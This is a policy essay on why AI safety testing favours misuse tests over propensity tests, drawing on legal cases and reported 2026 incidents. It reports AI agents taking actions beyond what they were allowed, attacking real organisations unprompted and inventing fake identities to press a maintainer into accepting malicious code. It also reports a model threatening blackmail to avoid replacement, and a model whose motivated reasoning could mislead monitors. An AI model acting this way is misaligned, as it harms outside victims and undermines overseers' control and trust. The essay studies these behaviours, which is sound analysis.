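The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify what they govern so that officials can count, tax and control it from a distance. In one of his examples, officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield. Foresters reduced the forest to a table of wood volumes, and later replanted it in rows of a single species to match the table. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones often grew poorly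 because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood, which kept the soil healthy but weren't included in the table. AI testing could go wrong in a similar way if officials' lists of dangers included terrorists but not a model that attacks somebody without being told to.

Officials may also want a number to defend their decisions. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on numbers most when they face distrust from outsiders, because a figure that follows from fixed rules is hard to dismiss as favouritism. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, tightened its cost-benefit analysis of dams and flood defences as railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. Actuaries in Victorian Britain, by contrast, enjoyed more trust and could insist on their own judgement when a parliamentary committee wanted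 fixed rules.

CAISI is more like the Corps than the actuaries, since it has little money, no permanent leader and members of Congress asking questions. If Porter was right, it should value findings like its estimate that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier. Officials can repeat that figure, and opponents can't easily dismiss it as opinion. What looks like a scientific preference for easy measurements may therefore come partly from political pressure.

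### A danger without a number, and a number without a use

Legibility and measurability often go together, but each can exist without the other. A minister who hears that a terrorist group could ask a chatbot how to make a deadly virus needs no measurement to understand the danger or to think of who should deal with it, such as the police and the health department. Yet measurements of that danger are poor. The 153-person laboratory trial could not establish whether mid-2025 models made novices more or less likely to succeed.

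OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large and the comparison is clear, but a minister could not tell from it whether Astra was safe to release, because they would not know how serious Sol's rate was and there is no agreed limit to compare Astra's with.

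Hacking is both legible and measurable, so either explanation fits the growth of cyber testing. Biology is more useful for distinguishing the two, because AISI made it an early priority even though valid results were hard to get. Legibility explains that choice much better than measurability does. But an official might also put biology first simply because a pandemic could kill millions of people.

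### Why legibility might shape what gets tested

AISI gets its budget from a government department, and CAISI needs the support of Congress and the White House. Both therefore have to persuade non-specialists that their work matters. AISI writes with these readers in mind, and in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it set out to offer "accessible, data-driven insights" and to build a shared understanding among governments, industry and the public.

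Misuse fits the laws and agencies that governments already have. The United States has had a specific criminal law against biological weapons since 1990, and the FBI set up a directorate for weapons of mass destruction in 2006. Britain has had a law against computer misuse since 1990. These laws were written for people who meant to do something. If a model breaks into a company's network while trying to finish a task, the police may find nobody who intended the break-in. Officials know whom to call about a worrying biology result but may not know who handles a model that sometimes exceeds its instructions.

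President Trump gave an example of this way of thinking in September 2026, when reporters asked about AI safety after a lunch with technology executives. He praised the companies' self-regulation and added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI" (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Both bodies mainly investigate and prosecute people and organisations, but the remark was about AI in general, so it is only suggestive.

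The last step, that testers respond by favouring misuse, is the hardest to check. One version of it fits AISI's history fairly well. Irving, its former chief scientist, observed that the institute gained freedom as it produced results. Misuse tests that ministers could understand may have earned the trust that AISI later used to study sabotage. That would explain why AISI published misuse tests before propensity tests, but Irving did not describe this as a plan, and immature methods for testing propensity would have produced the same order.

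Bias weakens the argument that AI testing concentrates on misuse because misuse is something policymakers can understand and act on. Anyone can understand that a chatbot gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers, and Britain has equality laws and a regulator to enforce them. The government still removed bias from AISI's remit.

### What politicians have said and proposed

Politicians seem able to understand the idea of losing control of AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, raised it in October 2023 in the speech that announced the AI Safety Institute. He began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, then said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told listeners not to lose sleep over it. Decades of science fiction have made the basic idea familiar, so politicians probably have less trouble understanding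 it than knowing how seriously to take it and what to do.

American senators also heard early about both misuse and loss of control. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. At the same hearing the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned about losing control of AI. Amodei concentrated on misuse because it was both severe and close at hand, not because senators could understand it more easily.

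Official documents from 2023 put misuse first but also covered loss of control. In his October 2023 executive order (GovInfo), President Biden named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among AI's most pressing security risks. The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model also included models that could evade human control through deception. A month earlier, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies had promised to test for risks including weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-replication, bias and other risks to society.

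Apart from the risks to society, every item on that list is an ability. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself, but not its tendency to do so. The commitments may also have led companies to adopt official priorities in their testing, since their later safety frameworks concentrate on many of the same subjects. However, the companies negotiated the commitments with the White House, so they could instead have influenced the officials' priorities.

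The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, addressed biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It fits the legibility explanation well, because agencies and laws already covered each of those threats.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a partial exception to the focus on misuse. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, two years after they led the hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. The harms it covers include weaponisation by an adversary, but also "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenarios", in which a system can act against its instructions, go beyond its intended scope or subvert attempts to shut it down.

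Two senators from different parties were able to put a model's tendencies into a bill ten months before the incidents of July 2026. Their definition is easy to read but would be hard for a tester to use. Taken literally, it covers a chatbot that answers in English after being told to use French. The bill would also place the programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so even legislators who took loss of control seriously chose an agency with expertise in a different field.

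By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The nonprofit running it, ControlAI, campaigns mainly about the danger of losing control of superintelligent AI. The supporters chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of Parliament, but their support shows that the subject is not too obscure for politicians.

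A survey that asked legislators separately about misuse and loss of control would be better evidence. Polls of the public are a poor substitute. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Neither figure shows which kind of harm people had in mind.

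### The incidents of July and August 2026

The summer of 2026 was close to a natural experiment on legibility. Within a few weeks, several organisations disclosed that models had attacked real targets without being told to. If legibility shapes testing, interest in propensity tests should have grown once officials had examples this easy to understand.

OpenAI made the first disclosure in July, about the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported its three cases of unauthorised access, and it later found a fourth. In a much larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic says that in all four cases the model had been told it was in a simulation without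 internet access, but an outside partner's mistake had left it connected.

AISI published its own incident report on 4 August. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions were in one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm as a result.

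On the same day, OpenAI disclosed another incident, at the testing firm Irregular. A made-up target in a test happened to share its name with a real website, and a model that should have been offline attacked the real site.

Officials can understand a story about fake identities and an attempt to trick a volunteer without knowing any machine learning. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) gives the behaviour a plain name, "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never intended. Two weeks before its incident report, AISI had published evidence of a related problem, cheating in cyber tests, including one attempt that could have succeeded on less secure infrastructure. But it presented most of that evidence as percentages of test runs, with no outside victim.

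The stories were easy to understand but harder to interpret. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task was impossible within the rules. AISI also could not say how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. The one-in-five rate for Mythos 5 is therefore not an estimate of how often it would attack people in ordinary use, but an official who remembered only the fake identities could easily mistake it for one.

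### What changed afterwards

British ministers responded quickly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that two leading models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take". AISI concluded more broadly that harm could come from capable agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing models. By October the government had promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI.

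In Washington, the change came between June and the end of September. The June executive order called for benchmarks of cyber capabilities, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes it as an attempt to reduce security threats. The voluntary accord that the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September also covered alignment.

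The wording of the accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is good evidence for the legibility explanation. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", the same three examples that appear in CAISI's remit. The only misbehaviour the clause specifies is unintended hacking, which had been in the news all summer. The clause does not mention deception or sabotage.

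The accord leaves the checking to the companies and their auditors, under a committee of each company's board. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later, but on the day of the signing Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. Officials had understood the risk well enough to ask companies for promises about it, but CAISI, their own testing centre, still had too small a budget to study it.

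Companies changed their testing too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation. It also introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, so a bad propensity result can now change a decision there. Its engineers needed little help understanding the danger, since their own models had caused the damage. OpenAI also had reason for caution because it had concluded that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

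AISI responded with a new test. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this.

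Some findings would make sense to anyone who has managed staff. In the ten scenarios that most often produced bad behaviour, Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it took as permission in 44% of runs. When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, unsanctioned actions on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to four of 49. This gives people who deploy agents something simple to do, although four in 49 is still too many for a system with internet access.

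The headline result is harder for an official to use because it seems to contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol, and AISI found it worse. Both could be right, because OpenAI simulated everyday coding work while AISI set hard hacking challenges with the safeguards off. Astra's reasoning also complicates AISI's figure. In AISI's October follow-up, which put Astra's rate at 32%, Astra's reasoning included a statement in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. An official would have to understand all of this before deciding which result mattered more.

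In the follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the study, in none, possibly because it recognised the test. When Mythos 5 didn't try, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm. The researchers also suspect it of "motivated reasoning" because it gave bad arguments that its target was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. Such arguments could mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

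### Was propensity testing growing already?

AISI was already publishing on propensity tests before the incident of 28 July. Its list up to late October 2026 has five posts on them, four from the eight months before the incident and one from the three months after (two if the October follow-up counts). The numbers are tiny, and research takes time to publish, but they do not show a jump after the incident.

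AISI put propensity on its research agenda on 6 May 2025, before the news that a defender of the legibility explanation could credit with making the risk legible. About two weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, would often threaten to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The story spread widely, and AISI's first propensity test came out six months later.

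The incidents did change what AISI tested. Its earlier scenarios mainly covered sabotage of safety research, while the September test covered attacks on outsiders. Souly and colleagues wrote that they had based it on recently observed cases. They finished it within two months, probably because AISI had already adapted its simulation software for the sabotage work. The change does not show that AISI's researchers were responding to what ministers could understand, since a real failure is also a good scientific reason to design a test.

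The incidents also made propensity easier to measure, which confounds the natural experiment. After July, AISI's researchers had a confirmed example to work from, which they had lacked when they looked for sabotage. Any growth in propensity testing after the summer could come from having that example as easily as from political interest.

Legibility better explains American policy. The June order and the September accord came from the same White House less than four months apart, but only the accord covered alignment, and the incidents are the most obvious reason. In October, NIST and two security agencies defined a "control incident", which gave officials a category they could use to count such events and ask for reports of them.

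Scott's foresters suggest some caution about that category. It covers only significant actions that compromise an operator's controls, which describes the summer's attacks well. A model that quietly did poor work on safety research might never meet the definition. If funding follows the category, testers could do more propensity testing but neglect the kind of sabotage that AISI set out to find in 2025.

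## Legal defensibility: evidence that survives a challenge

An official who understands a risk may still have to prove it to a judge. A company can sue a regulator that orders it to withdraw a model, and victims can sue a company if a model it releases does damage. According to the legal defensibility explanation, testers prefer to test for misuse because the results would hold up better in court.

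The argument has four steps. Regulators and companies expect they may have to defend AI decisions in court. Judges want evidence that a risk is real and large enough to matter. Misuse tests supply such evidence better than propensity tests do. Testers know this and choose their subjects accordingly. Legal defensibility predicts some of the same choices as legibility, because a judge is the kind of sceptical outsider that Porter thought drives officials towards numbers. The two explanations differ in the scrutiny they involve, since a minister may act on a vivid story that opposing lawyers would search for weaknesses.

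### Two exhibits

Older cases about chemicals, cars and medicines are a useful guide to how judges might treat AI test results. To apply them, consider two hypothetical test results for the same model.

For the cyber score, the testers told the model to break into a simulated company network. It completed the attack in eight of ten runs. Software confirmed each success, and staff read the transcripts to rule out cheating.

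The sabotage rate comes from 300 simulated tasks in which the model worked as a research assistant at a made-up AI company. It sabotaged nine of them, or 3%, without being told to misbehave. In four of those nine, its reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test.

The sabotage rate is more precise than the cyber score. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, while the cyber score's runs from about 49% to 94%. But precision matters little for the cyber score, because one genuine success proves that the model can do the task. The sabotage rate is useful mainly for estimating how often the model would sabotage real work, and only if the 300 tasks resemble that work.

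### Significant risk: the benzene decision

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Companies would have had to invest about $266 million and spend nearly $200 million more in the first year. Most of OSHA's evidence of harm came from exposures well above ten parts per million. For lower exposures it relied on a policy of assuming that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless somebody proves otherwise.

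The US Supreme Court rejected the new limit. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers facing a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

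OSHA lost because it did not make the finding that the law required, not because the risk was plainly tiny. An industry witness had given an estimate, which OSHA rejected, of at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to about 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his example of a trivial one.

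A regulator might make a similar mistake by concluding that the 3% sabotage rate far exceeds a risk of one in a thousand. The 3% measures how often the model misbehaves in a simulation, not the chance that somebody gets hurt. To estimate that chance, the regulator would have to work out how often the model meets such situations in real work, and how often its sabotage would escape notice and do damage. Propensity tests often put models in unusual situations, much as the benzene studies covered unusually heavy exposure, so in both cases it is hard to work out what happens under ordinary conditions.

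The regulator would need some of the same reasoning to rely on the cyber score, since real networks have defenders and most users are not criminals. But it could point to criminals who already break into company networks and to records of what their attacks cost. That makes the cyber score stronger evidence, although it would not be enough by itself.

The decision creates the most difficulty for a regulator who wants to treat every advanced model as dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. Tests cannot prove that a model lacks a harmful tendency, so such a rule would amount to a ban. Stevens noted that Congress had made companies prove the safety of some substances. Congress could do the same for AI. The decision is also limited as a precedent, because the Court was interpreting one workplace safety law and only three of the nine justices joined the part about the burden of proof.

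### Reasoned decisions: State Farm

American judges can overturn a regulation if the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Justice White (1983) explained that standard in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, a case about the government's decision to cancel a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency doubted that the rule would save many lives, because manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars and owners could easily detach most of those belts. The court sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, even though the agency accepted that they worked.

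Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Judges may overturn the decision if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, but they may not replace the agency's judgement with their own. An agency can act on incomplete data if it gives its reasons. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes this standard as a demanding version of a duty that courts have applied for more than a century.

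An agency could use either the cyber score or the sabotage rate as evidence. The cyber score supports a simple argument that the model can break into networks, so its developer must add safeguards. To use the sabotage rate, the agency would also have to explain why it trusted a simulation that the model sometimes recognised as one. This is harder to justify, but judges give agencies considerable latitude on such technical questions.

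State Farm also gives an agency a reason not to ignore propensity. If officials had both results in their files but discussed only the cyber score before approving the model, a challenger could argue that they had overlooked an important aspect of the problem, as the car safety agency did with airbags. An agency that expected this challenge would want somebody to have studied sabotage properly.

### Expert evidence: Daubert

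*State Farm* is about judges reviewing an agency's decision. In an ordinary lawsuit, such as a victim's claim against an AI company, the judge must first decide whether to admit an expert's evidence. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients and found none that linked the drug to birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data.

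The lower courts excluded the families' evidence because other scientists did not generally accept the methods. That rule dated from a 1923 case about an early lie detector, which used blood pressure to look for deception. The Supreme Court replaced it with a more flexible inquiry. A judge should consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
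- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- how widely scientists accept it

The cyber score does well on most of these. Other testers can repeat the exercise, software can confirm a success, and security specialists have used similar exercises for years. The sabotage rate does worst on error rate. People can correct false alarms by reading the transcripts, as AISI's staff did, but nobody knows how often a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. There is also no settled standard for how realistic a simulation must be. A judge might still admit the sabotage rate, since the Supreme Court considered cross-examination the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

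The evidence must also fit the question in dispute. The Supreme Court's example was that the phase of the moon can show whether a night was dark but not, without some scientific link, whether a person was likely to behave irrationally that night. The cyber score would fit a case about a criminal who used the model to rob a bank. If a hospital sued because a model had attacked its computers without being told to, both sides would already know that the model was capable of it. The hospital would need to show that the developer should have expected the attack, and a test of the model's tendencies would be much more useful for that than the cyber score.

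### Precaution: Pfizer

European judges have given regulators more freedom to act early. In 1998 EU governments banned the use of four antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. They feared that bacteria in animals would develop resistance and pass it on to people, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs. Pfizer, the only maker of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had supplied much of the evidence.

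Pfizer lost. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court held that the EU could act without conclusive evidence and before people suffered harm, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. The EU needed as thorough an assessment as the available science allowed, drawing on independent experts. If it departed from their opinion, it had to give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges also took into account that antibiotic resistance is practically irreversible.

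Both exhibits would probably meet this standard. The cyber score is stronger evidence, but a 3% sabotage rate is more than conjecture, and losing control of an advanced model might also be irreversible. Without a propensity test, an EU regulator worried about sabotage might have only a theory, and a company could call the risk purely hypothetical. The Pfizer judgment gives European officials a reason to want propensity tests, because even an imperfect result could help them justify acting.

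### Do testers have judges in mind?

The cyber score has a clear advantage under the benzene and Daubert standards, and a smaller one under State Farm and Pfizer. That would affect what gets tested only if testers considered how their evidence would fare in court when choosing subjects, and there is little sign that the government institutes do. AISI and CAISI cannot approve or block a model, so they make no such decision for a company to challenge. AISI has explained its choice of subjects several times without mentioning courts. It was also testing for chemical and biological misuse by early 2024, more than two years before the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models.

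Companies have more to fear from lawsuits, and this might discourage them from propensity testing even if the results were good evidence. Opponents in an American lawsuit can demand internal documents, and a propensity test that found sabotage could show that the company knew about the problem. A company that never ran the test would have no such result to hand over. Avoiding the test is still risky, since a victim could argue that a careful company would have run it.

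Lawyers may also influence what companies promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious company would make firm promises only where it could prove it had kept them, which is easier for weapons tests than for measures against loss of control. This may help preserve the frameworks' focus on weapons and hacking, but it did not create that focus, which was already present in frameworks companies published before California passed the law in September 2025.

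### What binding laws cover

Legislators who wanted enforceable laws have not avoided propensity, which suggests that legal defensibility is not what keeps testers away from it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address loss of control as well as weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, names the first four of these risks. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and resistance to changed goals among the possible sources. It also lists propensities among the things model evaluations can assess, though it does not require a propensity test for every risk.

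California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models that they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

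- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Only the weapons clause is plainly about misuse. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But that duty does not apply to deception in a test designed to elicit it, so the sabotage rate would probably not trigger a report. The exception is sensible, since companies might otherwise stop running such tests, but it means California treats misbehaviour in real use as more serious than misbehaviour on a test.

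New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from one of the same four kinds of weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A "safety incident" could include a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, but only if this gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

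Both states may have to defend these laws. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI.

These laws make the explanation hard to apply to the United States. Legal defensibility should matter more where rules can be enforced than where testing is voluntary. Yet the binding state laws cover models that evade control, while the remit of CAISI, which has no power to compel anyone, lists only misuse risks as examples. Britain's AISI also has no legal powers, but it does study loss of control.

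### The Mythos and Fable block

In June 2026 the US government blocked access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by placing export controls on them. A government might want strong test evidence for such a decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the evaluations seem to have had little influence.

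The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, it resulted from a struggle between people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

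The law may be part of the reason, because officials who expect little scrutiny from judges have less need for evidence that would satisfy a court. The main US export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the kind of review that State Farm describes. If the Commerce Department relied on that statute, Anthropic could not have overturned the block by arguing that the department had ignored the evidence, though it might have had other grounds, such as a constitutional violation.

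This is only one episode, and the account depends partly on unnamed sources. It still counts against the explanation, because the most forceful American action against an AI model in 2026 apparently did not depend on test evidence. Congress could make evidence matter more. Two House members have drafted a bill under which CAISI would license private organisations to audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

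### Lawsuits over a chatbot's behaviour

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Other families and users filed suits that November, some alleging that the chatbot reinforced delusions. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and introduced parental controls after his parents sued.

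These allegations are about how the chatbot treated its own users, not about people using it to attack others. The families evidently think they can prove that kind of behaviour in court. They can use real conversations, whereas anyone relying on the sabotage rate would have to persuade a judge that a simulation was realistic. Internal propensity tests could still become important evidence of what OpenAI knew. If a test before release had found that a model tended to go along with users' delusions, a family could ask why the company released the model.

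### Naming a risk and enforcing the rule

A defender of the explanation could reply that legislators may list loss of control in a law because it worries them, while regulators may enforce that law only where the evidence is firm. Companies would then learn which tests matter from the cases regulators bring rather than from the text of the law.

The EU is the best place to check this. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Commission officials would normally hold a structured dialogue with the company before issuing an order. In *How to report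 an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He adds that having to stop using a system until it is proven compliant could hurt a business more than a fine.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring, and the other covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing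 Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The choice of agency suggests hacking was a priority for the EU too.

The first inquiry into named companies, however, is about misbehaving models. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had left test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had described these as cases of lost control when she met the Commission's scientific advisers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

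The reply is therefore partly right. The Commission began this inquiry after real attacks that had identifiable victims and that the companies had admitted, not because of a propensity test. That is firmer evidence than either of the two exhibits. But the defender's argument also requires regulators to prefer misuse evidence, and the Commission has not publicly opened a comparable inquiry over a cyber or biology score. So far, the important difference seems to be between real events and test results of any kind.

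The case could still fail on a point of law. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks properly during their internal research.

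If the Commission takes that second approach, it will have to examine what OpenAI and Anthropic tested beforehand. Cyber scores would not help the companies much, because a high score would show that they knew the model could break into other systems. They would have a stronger defence if they could show that they had also tested whether it would do so without being told. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission has already asked how each company has changed its risk assessments since the incidents.

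## Telling the explanations apart

The European Commission's inquiry may establish what OpenAI and Anthropic tested before the July incidents, but a list of tests does not show why a company chose them. All five explanations predict a lean towards misuse, but they make different predictions about how the mix of tests would shift if something changed, such as the cost of a test, the wording of a remit or the news.

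### A constructed example

An invented example makes those differences easier to see. A tester has 100 staff-days to divide between misuse and propensity. A usable result costs 5 days for misuse and 20 for propensity. The value of each kind grows with the square root of the number of results, so four results are worth twice as much as one. If the tester spends m days on misuse and p days on propensity, the total value is:

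V = √(m/5) + √(p/20)

Under the best plan, an extra day would add the same value on either subject. That happens when 5m = 20p, which makes m four times p, so the tester should spend 80 days on misuse and 20 on propensity. Each explanation then predicts a different response to a change:

| Explanation | What changes | Best split, misuse/propensity |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | Nothing | 80/20 |
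| Measurability | A propensity result now costs 10 days | 67/33 |
| Mandate | The government allows only misuse tests | 100/0 |
| Classified expertise | Secret knowledge halves the cost of a misuse result | 89/11 |
| Legibility | An incident doubles the weight officials give propensity | 50/50 |
| Legal defensibility | Propensity results count for nothing until the method meets a standard of proof | 100/0 before, 80/20 after |

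In these figures, a subject's share of the days is proportional to w²/c, where w is the weight officials give the subject and c is the number of days a result takes.

If measurability explains the focus on misuse, the mix of tests should shift gradually as tools improve. Under a misuse-only mandate, better tools would make no difference. If legal defensibility is the reason, the mix should jump when the method meets the legal standard. For example, if the time needed for a propensity result fell to 10 days before the method met that standard, the split would stay at 100/0 until it did, then go straight to 67/33. If legibility is the reason, the change should also be sudden, but it would follow the news and need no improvement in the tests. If classified expertise is the reason, testers with security clearances should lean further towards misuse than testers without them.

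The 80/20 plan produces 16 misuse results and only one propensity result, so a count of published results would exaggerate how far this tester's effort leans towards misuse. A tester for whom both kinds of result took the same effort, but who gave misuse twice the weight, would also choose 80/20. A single snapshot of the testing mix is therefore weak evidence for any of the explanations, and changes over time are more useful.

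### What companies tested in 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic chose many of their testing topics before AISI existed and before any binding law covered advanced models. In August 2022, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and it eventually worked with more than 50. The *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) lists 12 areas of risk. Only disinformation, weapons and cybersecurity are plainly about misuse. The others include hallucination, bias, privacy, economic effects, overreliance and "risky emergent behaviors", such as seeking power.

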